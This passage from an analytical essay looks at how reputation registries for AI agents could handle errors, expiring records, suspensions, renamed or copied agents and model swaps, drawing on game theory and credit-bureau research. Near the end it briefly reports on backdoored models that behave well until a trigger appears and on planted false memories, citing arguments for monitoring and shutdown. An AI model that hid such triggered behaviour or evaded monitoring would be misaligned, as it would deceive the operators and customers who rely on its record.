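In the calculation for groups, mistaken bad labels are 500 times as frequent as mistaken good ones. The trap would disappear if observers gave mistaken good labels 0.25 per cent of the time instead of 0.01 per cent, because they would keep labelling a few agents good and others could then recover by joining them. For one group of norms, Wei and colleagues find no second equilibrium when mistaken bad labels are at most about 20 times as frequent as mistaken good ones.

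Mistaken good labels also have a cost, since they make free riders harder to identify. But the two kinds of error affect cooperation very differently. For small error rates, the payoff under the 128 norms, as a share of the maximum, is approximately

1 − 3μₑ − 2μ_B,

where μₑ is the rate at which agents fail to contribute and μ_B the rate of mistaken bad labels. Mistaken good labels have no direct effect of this size. They mainly raise the benefit needed to keep free riders out, and at a rate of 2 per cent they raise the minimum R by only about 0.013.

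A registry could easily create the dangerous imbalance by publishing every complaint at once but demanding proof before it records good work. Mistaken bad labels would then greatly outnumber mistaken good ones. Wei and colleagues suggest limiting unfounded accusations and giving bad agents a reasonable chance to recover even when few good agents remain. A registry could provide that chance by letting a bad agent earn a good label through a verified test job, which does not depend on finding good partners.

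Permanent strike counts are also harder to sustain in groups. Clark and colleagues extend their rule so that agents contribute only if every member of the group is in good standing. With the values from the shared job, g = 0.25 and l = 3.75, the highest permissible g falls from 0.79 in pairs to 0.42 in groups of three and 0.22 in groups of five. The rule therefore fails in groups of five, where 0.25 is above the limit. It cannot work in Wei and colleagues' game for a group of any size, because withholding a contribution there saves the same amount whatever the others do, as in the donation game.

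### When permanent labels are workable

Permanent labels based on an agent's own acts are therefore best suited to jobs like the shared one, where an agent loses heavily if it does its part and its partner does not. The longer agents stay, the more strikes the registry must allow. It also needs a steady flow of newcomers with clean records to replace the agents it excludes. Operators of excluded agents can get the same clean start by whitewashing, which weakens the deterrent.

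The problem is easier in many markets because only one side can cheat. Clark and colleagues point out in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* that permanent strike counts can always support full cooperation in this case, if K suits the error rate and how long agents stay. If buyers always pay, only suppliers need records. A buyer can then refuse a badly rated supplier without getting a strike, so one bad record does not create others.

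This example again uses honest suppliers that fail one job in fifty, and assumes they stay in the market for an average of 100 jobs. The table shows what happens if all suppliers are honest, and what a newcomer would lose by cheating once.

| Strikes for permanent exclusion | Honest suppliers excluded at any time | Newcomer's loss from cheating once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | profit on 33 jobs |
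| 5 | 13% | profit on 6.3 jobs |
| 6 | 9% | profit on 4.2 jobs |
| 10 | 1.7% | profit on 0.8 jobs |

A newcomer's loss, in jobs, equals the share of honest suppliers excluded multiplied by (1 − ε)/ε, which is 49 here. At this error rate, the registry therefore cannot exclude fewer honest suppliers without weakening the deterrent in the same proportion.

Suppose suppliers receive payment in advance and keep 20 per cent of the price as profit. A supplier that takes the money and does nothing saves the other 80 per cent, or four times its usual profit. The registry can then allow at most six strikes, which leaves about one honest supplier in eleven excluded at any time.

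More accurate records improve both columns. If outages and mistaken reports together affected only one job in 500, a two-strike rule would exclude 2.7 per cent of honest suppliers and cost a cheating newcomer the profit on almost 14 jobs.

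## Labels that expire with time

In the last example, an honest supplier that reached its strike limit never returned to the market. A registry could instead suspend such a supplier temporarily and then restore its good standing. The right length for a suspension depends on how often the registry suspends honest agents by mistake and how often it catches cheats.

### How long a suspension should last

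The following simplified model is an illustration and does not come from the literature. In each round, every agent is a donor once and a recipient once. Agents in good standing help each other and refuse suspended agents without penalty, while suspended agents help nobody. The registry wrongly suspends each honest agent in good standing with probability ε per round. Suspensions last T rounds on average, and no agent leaves the population.

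Let G be the share of agents in good standing. In each round, a share εG of the population enters suspension and a share (1 − G)/T returns from it. The two are equal once the population has settled down, which gives

G = 1/(1 + εT).

An agent in good standing meets partners in good standing a share G of the time, so it earns G(b − c) per round. It is in good standing for only a share G of all rounds, so its long-run average is G²(b − c) per round. After a suspension, the agent is back where it was but T rounds later, so it loses T rounds of average earnings.

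Let q now stand for the amount that a defection adds to the probability of suspension. A defection saves c, so agents cooperate if

q(b − c)T/(1 + εT)² > c.

The table uses ε = 0.02, q = 0.05, b = 5 and c = 1. Defecting saves an agent 1, so agents are deterred from defecting only if the expected loss in the last column is greater than 1.

| Average suspension | Agents in good standing | Average earnings per round | Expected loss from one defection |
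|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rounds | 94% | 3.56 | 0.53 |
| 7 rounds | 88% | 3.08 | 1.08 |
| 50 rounds | 50% | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 200 rounds | 20% | 0.16 | 1.60 |
| 400 rounds | 11% | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Permanent | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Suspensions of about 6 to 394 rounds deter defection, and permanent ones do not. The expected loss peaks at T = 1/ε, here 50 rounds, when half of all agents are suspended. Beyond that point, good standing loses value faster than the suspension grows, because an agent in good standing can hardly find a partner. (Permanent exclusion could work in the previous section only because newcomers kept replacing the excluded agents.)

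At the peak, deterrence requires q/ε > 4c/(b − c). With b = 5 and c = 1, q must exceed ε. If a defection adds less than 2 percentage points to the 2 per cent risk that honest agents already face, no length of suspension will deter it.

Among suspensions long enough to deter defection, the shortest lowers average earnings the least. At 6.4 rounds, 89 per cent of agents are in good standing and average earnings are 3.15. A designer who is unsure of the numbers should still add a margin, because a slightly short suspension does not deter defection, while a slightly long one lowers earnings only a little. Ten rounds would lower average earnings to 2.78, but would still deter defection if help were worth 4 instead of 5.

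Better detection allows much shorter suspensions. If a defection added 20 percentage points to the risk of suspension instead of 5, suspensions of 1.3 rounds would be enough and average earnings would rise to 3.80. Halving the rate of false suspensions would help less in this example, since the shortest effective suspension would fall only to 5.6 rounds and earnings would rise to 3.59.

The model assumes that agents value distant rounds as much as the next one. An operator that plans to retire its agent next week has little to lose from a suspension of any length.

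### Forgetting factors

Many reputation systems compute a score and have no separate suspensions. They can make old reports expire gradually by giving them less weight. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, describe a widely applicable version. The system keeps two running totals for each agent, r for good reports and s for bad ones, and estimates the probability that the next job will go well as

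(r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

An agent without any reports therefore starts at 0.5. Before adding a new report, the system multiplies both totals by a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. The newest report has weight 1, the one before it λ, the next λ², and so on. These weights add up to at most 1/(1 − λ), which roughly measures how many recent reports determine the score. It is 10 for λ = 0.9 and 100 for λ = 0.99. The system needs to store only the two totals, however long the agent's history is.

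In one of Jøsang and Ismail's examples, an agent receives 25 good reports followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, its score would fall below 0.5 only after 26 bad reports, but with λ = 0.9 seven are enough. Forgetting thus limits how long old good reports can offset new bad ones. Under the uncapped scores described earlier, an agent with a long good record could file many false reports before its score fell below the threshold of 2/3. Under the formula above with λ = 0.9, even an agent with a perfect record falls below 2/3 after four bad reports in a row.

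A forgetting factor also limits how high a score can go. With λ = 0.9, r can never exceed 10, so an agent that never fails scores at most 11/12, or about 0.92. Purchasers need to know λ before they set a threshold, because one that required 0.95 here would reject every supplier.

Jøsang and Ismail's factor applies once per report. An agent that nobody hires gets no new reports, so its totals never shrink and its bad score stays where it is. Old reports expire with time only if the system applies the factor at fixed time intervals. For example, a supplier with five bad reports and no good ones has a score of 0.14. If the system multiplies both totals by 0.9 every week, the score rises to 0.27 after ten weeks without work and 0.45 after thirty. An idle supplier with a perfect record would fall from 0.92 to 0.59 over the same thirty weeks, so both would end up close to a newcomer's score of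 0.5.

### Labels that fade to "unknown"

When a label fades completely, others must decide how to treat an agent they know nothing about. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) adds this third state, "unknown", to the donation game with shared labels. The recipient's label is available with probability f. Otherwise, the donor and all observers regard the recipient as unknown.

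Full cooperation is stable in this model only if donors help unknown recipients as well as good ones. They must earn a good label by doing so and a bad one by refusing. Kim and Murase compare this with the legal principle that a person is innocent until proven guilty. Cooperation also requires

fb > c,

which is the same condition as for discriminators in the basic model: more than 20 per cent of labels must be available if b = 5 and c = 1. Since donors treat unknown agents as good, the loss of a good label does no harm, and the condition is really a limit on how quickly bad labels may fade.

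In a second version of the model, observers miss some of the donors' acts, and a donor whose act they miss keeps its old label. The condition for stable cooperation stays the same even if observers miss most acts. Observers are less likely to judge any given act, but each label lasts longer and is therefore worth more, and the two effects cancel exactly. So when a registry receives no report about a job, leaving the old label in place is safer for deterrence than resetting it to unknown.

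The result assumes that agents stay long enough for observers to judge them again. If observers see one act in fifty and a typical agent stays for twenty rounds, most bad labels are permanent in practice, and an agent with a bad label gains little by cooperating. The result also depends on shared labels, because agents that judge separately disagree more when they see less.

Kim and Murase find that costly punishment can make up for expired labels. If donors give up 0.5 to take 4 away from each bad recipient, instead of just refusing to help, the share of labels that must survive falls from 20 to 11 per cent. Purchasing agents would need a way to impose such a loss, since refusing an order is not enough.

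### Records of quality that changes

The labels discussed so far are meant to deter cheating. Buyers also use records to find out which sellers are competent, and a seller's competence can change even when its incentives don't. *Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) shows that complete and accurate records can end all trade in such a market.

The following numbers fit their model. A good seller's work is worth 2 to a buyer, a bad seller's work is worth nothing, and both cost the seller 1 to produce. Each seller has one chance to sell per week on average, and its quality is redrawn about every ten weeks, with a 40 per cent chance of being good. Buyers compete, so they pay what they expect the work to be worth, then truthfully report what they got. Work from a random seller is worth 0.8 on average, which is less than it costs to produce, so trade depends on telling good sellers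 from bad ones.

If the registry publishes every report for ever, a single bad report ends a seller's trade. The seller is certainly bad when it gets the report. Its chance of having become good then rises over the weeks towards 40 per cent, but never exceeds it. Buyers will pay the seller's cost of 1 only if that chance is at least 50 per cent, so the seller never sells again. Every good seller eventually turns bad, sells one worthless job and gets a bad report. The market therefore closes in the long run, even if buyers know every seller's quality at the start. Better verification wouldn't help, because every report in this model is already true.

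Deleting old bad reports solves the problem. Sellers whose reports have expired join a pool of sellers with no record, and buyers cannot tell them apart from the rest. Buyers will try sellers from the pool as long as its average quality is high enough. The table applies Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's formulas to the example, assuming the registry keeps no good reports. The last column compares the gains from trade with those in a market where buyers always know each seller's current quality.

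| Bad reports last | Sellers able to sell | Good sellers among them | Gains from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 70% | 57% | 23% |
| 7 weeks | 42% | 80% | 63% |
| 20 weeks | 27% | 87% | 50% |
| 100 weeks | 8% | 88% | 15% |
| For ever | 0% | – | 0% |

If bad reports last less than about half a week, the pool contains so many bad sellers that nobody buys. The best length for a report is just under seven weeks. By then a seller with a bad report has only a 20 per cent chance of having become good, and a buyer who knew about the report would expect to lose 0.6 on the purchase. The market as a whole still gains from the purchase, because it reveals whether the seller has recovered, and a recovered seller can go on selling. No individual buyer would accept that loss for the benefit of later buyers, so the registry has to hide the old report.

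Good reports must expire much sooner than bad ones. In the example, if bad reports last seven weeks, good ones can last at most about 1.6 weeks. A good report separates a good seller from the sellers with no record. If good reports last too long, the average quality of the sellers with no record falls so low that buyers avoid them all, and sellers whose bad reports have expired can no longer return to the market. Good reports that stay within the limit change prices but not the total gains from trade.

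Good reports also have a stronger effect, because a seller with a good report finds buyers easily and usually earns another before the first expires. *Memory and Screening* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2014) illustrates the difference with an earlier model in which quality is fixed. Suppose half of all borrowers always repay, the other half always default, and each has one chance to borrow per year. If a credit bureau records only defaults and keeps them for four years, a borrower without a record must repay 1.20 for every 1 borrowed. If the bureau also keeps repayments for four years, the figure rises to almost 12.

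In that earlier model, bad records should last as long as possible, because a bad borrower never improves. The case for deleting accurate bad reports therefore depends on the chance that the agent has changed. Neither model includes false reports, which are a separate reason to let records expire, as in the suspension model above.

Expiry is most needed where the average seller isn't worth buying from. When an unknown seller's work is worth more than its cost on average, permanent records would not close the market, though Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo find that hiding some old reports would still increase the gains from trade. They also find that a monopoly platform that charges a fee on each sale would choose the best length of time to keep records on its own, since it could capture all the gains. A registry that competes with others or earns nothing from sales lacks that incentive.

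### When forgetting a failure restores effort

*Bankruptcy* (Elul and Gottardi, 2011) studies credit markets in which borrowers choose how hard to work. Safe borrowers always succeed, while risky borrowers sometimes fail, more often if they make no effort. A credit bureau permanently records successes and erases each default with some probability.

An example that fits their assumptions shows why a default can end a borrower's access to loans. A project costs 1 and returns 1.5 if it succeeds. A risky borrower succeeds 80 per cent of the time with effort, which costs it 0.1, and 65 per cent of the time without. The project is worth funding only with effort, because without it the expected return is 0.975. Yet even with an interest-free loan, effort raises expected profit by only 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, which is less than the 0.1 it costs. The borrower will make the effort only if defaulting would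 also lose it future loans.

Once a default reveals that the borrower is risky, lenders expect no effort and refuse to lend. Forgetting the default puts the borrower back among those with clean records, where it again has a reputation to lose. But a borrower that expects the credit bureau to forget has less reason to avoid the first default. Elul and Gottardi find that some forgetting raises welfare if borrowers' incentives are strong enough or borrowers are not too risky on average. If neither condition holds, forgetting can still help if poor effort wastes little and borrowers are patient.

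Elul and Gottardi's bureau forgets failures and keeps successes, whereas Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo would delete successes first, because keeping them permanently would close their market when average quality is low. The two results apply to different conditions. In Elul and Gottardi's model, a borrower's type never changes, and forgetting is meant to restore effort. Where quality changes and most sellers are low quality, buyers mainly need a reason to keep trying sellers without a record, and long-lasting good reports remove that reason. A registry's operator would need to know which problem the registry has before deciding what to delete first.

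Elul and Gottardi also argue that forgetting requires regulation, because no lender would choose to ignore a past default. Of the 113 countries with credit bureaus in January 2007, more than 90 per cent limited how long bureaus could report bad information. Countries without a limit tended to have less private credit relative to their economies, but they may differ in many other ways. When the US Congress debated its own limits around 1970, supporters argued that old information was less reliable and that computers had little room for it. Opponents warned that honest borrowers would subsidise dishonest ones.

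### What happened when credit bureaus deleted records

US law requires credit bureaus to remove a personal bankruptcy from their reports after ten years. In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, Musto (2004) used data from the credit bureau Experian to follow about 44,000 people with a bankruptcy on record. The removal date depends on the calendar, not on the borrower's circumstances. Musto could therefore separate the effect of the missing information from the effect of time passing by comparing changes in the tenth year with changes in other years.

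Past bankrupts with the best scores gained most. Those who had been between the 40th and 50th percentiles of the general population moved up by 19 percentiles on average. In a slightly broader group, from the 33rd percentile to the 50th, removal added about $1,800 to total credit card limits. Borrowers with low scores gained almost nothing, presumably because the rest of their record still put lenders off.

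The improvement did not last. In April 1996, people who had lost the flag scored about 6 points higher than their July 1994 scores predicted. By September 1997, they scored 8 points lower than predicted. They also had more debt and more late payments than other consumers who started with the same scores. Musto concludes that the deletion led lenders to extend too much credit. Elul and Gottardi accept the evidence but not the conclusion, because forgetting can raise overall welfare even if those who benefit default more often afterwards.

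A Swedish reform had a more favourable outcome. Until October 2003, the main credit bureau deleted records of missed payments at the end of the calendar year in which they turned three years old, so they lasted three and a half years on average. From then on, it deleted each record after exactly three years. In *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?*, Bos and Nakamura (2014) compared borrowers before and after the change.

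Some of the harms that theory predicts appeared. Banks became stricter with borrowers who had a given score, and people whose records disappeared sooner defaulted more often. But total defaults did not rise, and borrowers got more credit overall. Bos and Nakamura conclude that the shorter period may have been an improvement, although they cannot show this. People whose records became completely clean applied for loans at almost twice the previous rate, and their scores stayed better for at least two years.

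The result may differ from Musto's because his records were of bankruptcies, which are stronger evidence about whether a person can repay. A Swedish record could come from an unpaid parking ticket or a disputed bill, for as little as 100 kronor (about $13). Bos and Nakamura note that many such lapses result from forgetfulness or accident and reveal little about ability to repay. Borrowers may also have taken more care once they had a good record to protect.

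Bos and Liberman found that the same Swedish reform, by deleting records of missed payments earlier, made people more likely to be employed and raised their incomes. Those records had apparently been keeping people out of jobs that had nothing to do with borrowing. Employers elsewhere may rely on such records less, since removing bankruptcy flags in the United States did not measurably change employment.

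These studies mainly follow the people whose records disappeared. A 2012 change in Chile let researchers study the effect on everyone else. Credit bureaus there had to stop reporting defaults for 2.8 million people, about 21 per cent of the adult population. In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018) used the deleted records to work out how each borrower's predicted risk changed when lenders could no longer see those records. They then compared how borrowing changed after the deletion for people whose predicted risk had risen and for people whose predicted risk had fallen.

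Borrowing rose by 11.8 per cent among those who now looked safer and fell by 6.4 per cent among those who now looked riskier. Total borrowing fell by 3.5 per cent. The largest increases in predicted risk were among poorer people who had never defaulted but had little credit history. Lenders could no longer tell them apart from poorer people who had defaulted, so they treated both groups as moderately risky. Seth Zimmerman, one of the researchers, says in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that "policies that restrict information hurt the kinds of people you intend to help".

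In 2017, US credit bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies, which produced a similar shift on a smaller scale. According to *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, people whose records were removed were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later, and their card limits rose by 6 per cent. Among people who had never had a public record, credit shifted from parts of the market where such records had been common to parts where they had been rare.

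Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2022), in *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets*, estimate that removing bankruptcy flags helps past bankrupts substantially and reduces total welfare modestly. Whether removal is worthwhile depends on how much weight one gives to the people it helps.

### Which lessons apply to agents

The Chilean result is likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to loans. If a registry deletes old complaints, purchasers will see more suppliers with short, clean records and will know that some of them have cheated. Honest newcomers have the same kind of record, so much of the harm will fall on them. A registry could reduce that harm by continuing to publish how many jobs a supplier has completed, but this would also distinguish established suppliers from those trying to return, which is the effect Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo warn about.

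Complaints about agents probably resemble Swedish missed payments more than American bankruptcies. They are easy to make, and many will result from outages or mistakes, which is a reason to let single complaints expire early. A proven fraud is closer to a bankruptcy, so the registry has more reason to keep it longer.

Expiry periods of three to ten years may suit people who borrow a few times a year, but they do not carry over to AI agents. An agent can complete thousands of jobs in a week, and its operator can replace the model behind it overnight. The relevant quantities in the models above are the number of jobs an agent misses during a suspension and the number of jobs between changes in its quality. An operator that can bring its agent back under a new name also does not have to wait for a record to expire, an escape that is harder for a bankrupt person.

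Forgetting is also harder to enforce on agents than on lenders. US law limits what credit bureaus may report, but Musto notes that it seems to allow a lender to use its own records of an older bankruptcy. Swedish lenders may not store what they see in a credit file. Nothing comparable stops a purchasing agent from copying a public registry every night and keeping the complaints that the registry later deletes.

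In the donation game this would not matter much. Donors there have no stake in what a recipient is like, and a donor that refuses an agent whose suspension has ended gets a bad label, from which it loses more than it saves by refusing. A buyer in a real market loses money on a bad supplier and usually faces no penalty for ordering elsewhere. If it has an old complaint that it thinks is still informative, it will use it, whatever score the registry currently gives the supplier.

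## Renamed, copied and modified agents

If agents can freely take new names, cheats can escape their records by whitewashing. Whitewashing also affects how the market must treat agents that have done nothing wrong.

### What free names cost a market

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) study a large market where agents meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with g = l = 1. An agent that cheats a cooperating partner therefore earns 2 instead of 1, and the partner loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a share α of the agents. Agents can look up the history of any name but can't tell a real newcomer from an old agent with a new name.

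If agents can't change their names, they can cooperate with everyone except those that broke the rules in the previous round. They then always cooperate, except when one makes a mistake or others punish it for that mistake. If agents can change their names freely, one can cheat, gain 1, and meet trusting partners under a new name in the next round.

Agents could still trust newcomers if they all stopped cooperating for ever as soon as anyone defected. In theory this deters cheating, but one mistyped key or malicious participant would end cooperation in the whole market.

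A sturdier solution makes newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established agent, the newcomer cooperates and the established agent defects with probability d. All other pairs cooperate. With a large population and rare mistakes, the required d follows from what each side gains and loses:

- A newcomer meets an established agent with probability 1 − α and then loses 2 with probability d, so its first round is worth 2d(1 − α) less than full cooperation.
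- An established agent meets a newcomer with probability α and then gains an extra 1 with probability d, so its round is worth dα more.
- The difference between the two is d(2 − α). A cheat that renames itself pays this only if it is still in the market next round, which has probability 1 − α.

An agent gains 1 by cheating, so deterring it requires d(1 − α)(2 − α) ≥ 1. If agents stay for ten rounds on average (α = 0.1), established agents must cheat newcomers at least 58 per cent of the time. A newcomer then earns slightly less than zero in its first round, and average earnings in the market fall by α/(2 − α), or 5 per cent. They fall by 11 per cent if agents stay for five rounds and by 0.5 per cent if they stay for 100.

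Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large and mistakes are rare, no equilibrium does appreciably better than one in which participants distrust newcomers. A market where new names are free therefore has to mistreat honest newcomers. If a new supplier accepts lower prices, its customers keep the difference, but if it handles only tiny orders until it has a record, nobody gains what it gives up.

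### The ceiling on what a bad label can cost

The same reasoning limits the force of any bad label. Let G be the value of future business to an established agent with a good label, B its value to the same agent with a bad label, and N its value to a newcomer. A new identity costs F. An agent with a bad label can keep its name, which is worth B, or change it, which is worth N − F. It will choose the better option, so the label can cost it at most

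G − (N − F) = F + (G − N).

If a bad label is worse for an agent than getting a new identity and accepting the newcomer's penalty, the agent will change its name. Making the label harsher or longer-lasting beyond that point has no effect.

Suppose a new identity costs a supplier the profit on two ordinary jobs, and newcomers give up the profit on another 2.5 jobs in discounts. The ceiling on the penalty is then the profit on 4.5 jobs, whether the registry excludes proven cheats for five jobs, for fifty or for ever. In the earlier example of payment in advance, a supplier that took the money and did nothing gained four times its usual profit. The ceiling is just high enough to deter this fraud, provided the registry catches every case. On an order ten times as large, the supplier would gain forty times its usual profit, and no bad label could deter the fraud.

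An honest supplier with a mistaken permanent label can also escape it by taking a new name, so whitewashing limits the harm from errors too. In Friedman and Resnick's dues-paying equilibrium, agents that defect by accident take new names and again accept the worse treatment given to newcomers.

A registry can discourage agents from cheating and then renaming themselves by charging more for identities, but fees affect agents unequally. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, participants stay for ten rounds on average and money matters a hundred times less to the wealthy than to the poor. The fee must be about 111 to deter the wealthy, but a poor participant would earn only about 10 during its stay, so it would not join.

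Successful agents may also need stronger deterrents than others, because a better reputation attracts larger orders. In the baseline example of Gatta and colleagues, an agent that cheats keeps 70 per cent of the value that customers entrust to it, while an honest agent earns a 6 per cent fee. If reputations change slowly and agents post no deposit, an impatient agent is more tempted to cheat as its reputation improves. This happens whenever 0.7(1 − β) > 0.06, where β is the weight the agent gives to the next period's income, which means any β below about 0.91.

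The penalty for misconduct can also be much smaller than the maximum, because a supplier with a long good record can cheat once and keep its name. Gatta and colleagues prove that, other things being equal, an agent is more tempted to cheat if it would keep more of its reputation afterwards.

### Erasing single entries

An agent that takes a new name loses its good reports along with its bad ones. A cheat would benefit far more from being able to delete individual entries. In *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, Clark and colleagues consider agents that can see each new entry in their record and choose whether to keep it. They prove that if such records contain only an agent's own acts, the only stable outcome is for every agent to defect.

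The proof starts with the record that earns its holder the most. An agent with this record can defect, keep the gain, delete the entry for that defection and begin the next round in the same position, so it never cooperates. If agents that always defect can earn that much, the others have no reason to cooperate either. Dues can still sustain cooperation when agents can only replace their whole record, because starting again then lowers their payoff.

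A registry would give suppliers this power if it published reviews only with the supplier's approval, or if it let suppliers report their own jobs and leave out the failures.

### One name per operator

Friedman and Resnick suggest a way to avoid both dues and fees. A certifier gives each participant one name per market and never issues a replacement. The name does not have to reveal who the participant is. Applied to operators, the procedure would work like this:

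1. The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, one public and one private. The public key will be its name in the market.
2. It disguises the public key by multiplying it by a random number, then sends it to the certifier with a signature that proves the operator's real identity.
3. The certifier checks that this operator has no name in the market yet and signs the disguised key.
4. The operator removes the disguise, and the certifier's signature remains valid.

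The certifier knows that the operator has a name but not which one, although it could guess if the operator used the name immediately. If participants in the model cooperate only with certified names, they return to full cooperation apart from mistakes, and newcomers do not have to accept worse treatment at first.

Companies could probably get around the one-name limit by setting up subsidiaries, so the certifier would need to check ownership. The limit also stops honest operators from escaping mistaken labels by taking a new name. A market that adopts it therefore has a greater need for rules that let bad labels end.

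### What a label can attach to

A human trader's name usually refers to one person, but an AI agent has several layers, and a registry could attach a label to any of them.

| Label attaches to | What the record covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | One running copy, such as a single chat session | It may end before it has a useful record |
| Configuration | Agents with the same model, instructions, tools and memory | It can change after every job |
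| Model | All agents built on one model | Many unrelated operators share the label |
| Operator | All agents that one person or organisation runs | It mixes agents with different skills |

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving instances identifiers that link to information about wider groups. An identifier could link to records of incidents involving that instance, its user, one version of the system or all versions. The paper compares this to an aircraft's tail number, which links to that plane's maintenance history. A registry could keep records at several of these levels, but it would still have to decide which level's label determines how others treat an agent.

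Labels for large groups weaken each member's incentive to help. Suppose observers judge one randomly chosen member of a group in each round and apply the result to every member in the next. If help has a benefit b = 5 and a cost c = 1, an agent in a group of n saves 1 by refusing to help and loses 5/n on average, so it gains by refusing in any group larger than five. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) analyses a fuller model with very large groups, a benefit of three times the cost and 2 per cent errors. When agents relied on group labels at least two thirds of the time, universal defection was the only stable outcome in the cases shown, even though all agents agreed on the labels.

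This is a serious objection to labels for models, because thousands of independent operators may use the same model, but it does not apply to labels for operators. If one operator runs all n agents, it loses 5 on each of them when it gets a bad label, and the chance that observers see the refusal is 1/n, so its expected loss is still 5 however many agents it runs. A new agent from a known operator can also share the operator's record and avoid a newcomer's dues.

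According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), identifiers could be useful beyond reputation by helping people restrict a particular agent that is causing harm, but could also help attackers single out agents and their users.

### Repairs, swaps and copies

When an operator changes an agent, the registry can keep the agent's old reports, delete them or carry some of them over. The effects are easiest to compare using the score described earlier, (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), where r and s are the numbers of good and bad reports. Suppose purchasers require a score of at least 0.9.

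One agent has 20 good reports and 10 bad ones, and its operator then repairs the fault so that every job succeeds. Another has 100 good reports and no bad ones, and its operator replaces the model with a cheaper one that fails three jobs in ten. The table shows the average number of jobs before the score reflects the change. For partial carry-over, the registry scales the old record down to ten reports with the same proportion of good ones.

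| Old reports | Repaired agent reaches 0.9 after | Downgraded agent falls below 0.9 after |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 78 jobs | 47 jobs |
| Carry over ten | 32 jobs | 2 jobs |
| Delete all | 8 jobs | at once |

**Repairs.** If the registry keeps all of an agent's reports after a repair, rival suppliers gain at the expense of the repaired agent and its potential customers. Deleting them all helps an operator that made a real repair, but it helps one that changes a single word in the instructions and calls it a repair just as much. In the example above, a cheat with a bad label had to pay two jobs' profit for a new identity. If claiming a repair gave the same fresh start for free, the ceiling would fall from 4.5 jobs' profit to 2.5, which is less than the gain from one ordinary fraud. The registry should therefore test the repair before removing bad reports and charge at least as much as a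 new identity costs.

If an agent keeps its record after a change, an operator that silently downgrades it benefits. An agent with 100 good reports can disappoint about 14 customers before its score falls below 0.9, and one with 1,000 can disappoint about 149. Deleting the record protects those customers but penalises operators that improve their agents, and some would put off security fixes to keep their score. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the old evidence expires and new tests are run when the model behind an advertised service changes. A good agent could then replace its lost record quickly, without waiting for customers to try it.

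The registry must know about a swap before it can respond. An operator has a reason to hide a downgrade and may not know that its supplier has updated the model. Regular unannounced test jobs would catch some of these changes.

**Copies.** Suppose an operator makes ten copies of an agent with 100 good reports. If each copy gets its own label with the full record, the operator can cheat with one copy, discard it and make another. The new copy avoids the newcomer's penalty, so the operator loses only the cost of making it. If every copy instead starts with no record, an honest operator faces the newcomer's penalty ten times, buyers lose information that was probably accurate, and established rivals gain.

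A single label for all ten copies avoids both problems as long as one operator runs them without changing them, because a failure by any copy then counts against the rest. The operator could still start a thousand copies for one day, collect payment in advance and disappear. The registry could prevent this by limiting the total value of unfinished prepaid orders under one label.

If the copies will go to different operators or be adapted to different tasks, the registry could divide the record among them. With ten reports each, every copy would score 0.92 instead of 0.99. Chan and colleagues also propose linking an agent's identifier to those of any agents it creates, so that investigators can trace a copy to its source.

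Outsiders can copy an agent too, by training an imitation on its answers. Such a copy should start as a newcomer, since its operator has not earned the original's record. An outsider may also attach the original's identifier to a different agent. Digital signatures that bind the identifier to the agent's output can help expose this.

### The argument that agents cannot hold a reputation

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek argue in *Dissociative Identity* (2026) that problems like these make reputation the wrong tool for language model agents. They list eight preconditions for a working reputation system, including lasting records, observable behaviour and identities that are hard to replace. Their core argument has three premises.

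Past ratings are useful only if the name still refers to the same entity. Hu and colleagues argue that existing schemes identify a container, such as a web address or a digital wallet, but do not check the configuration inside it. For this reason, they reject the comparison with aircraft, where changes to an airframe leave physical traces and require new certification.

**A reputation system works only if an agent's past conduct helps to predict its future conduct.** Hu and colleagues cite evidence that assigning a language model a different persona can make its output up to six times as toxic, and that models drift from their usual persona in long conversations. They also cite experiments with models that behaved well until a particular trigger appeared. If only large jobs contain the trigger, a good record on small jobs would not reveal it.

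Reputation needs sensitivity to sanctions, meaning that a bad rating must change what the agent does later. A bad rating does not alter a language model's weights, which normally stay fixed while it is in use. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", in which an operator writes into an agent's context that it has been punished. The agent may produce an apology and a promise to do better, but the effect ends when the operator clears the context.

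From these premises they conclude that reputation cannot discipline such agents and may do harm, because a high score encourages people to hand over more important tasks. They answer several objections:

- Companies have reputations without having bodies. Hu and colleagues reply that shareholders, managers and employees bear the consequences.
- Product reviews work. They reply that products are physically stable and that manufacturers are liable for defects.
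- Future models may learn continually and so remember sanctions. They reply that continual learning would also make behaviour less stable.
- The operator could bear the sanction. They accept this for today's services, which have identifiable operators, but expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents and some end up with no operator at all.

Hu and colleagues would rely instead on constraints that apply before an agent acts, together with constant monitoring and automatic shutdown. They would also bind each identity to a configuration, so that any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets the reputation. Cryptographic proofs could show that a configuration is unchanged without revealing its contents.

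If this rule were applied literally, an agent that stores notes about each customer would never build a record longer than one report, because its memory changes after every job. Hu and colleagues do not specify how large a change should trigger a reset. A workable version might reset the record after a change of model but not after an ordinary memory update. However, an agent could then keep its reputation after an attacker had planted false memories in it, which Hu and colleagues point out is possible.

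### Who needs to feel the sanction

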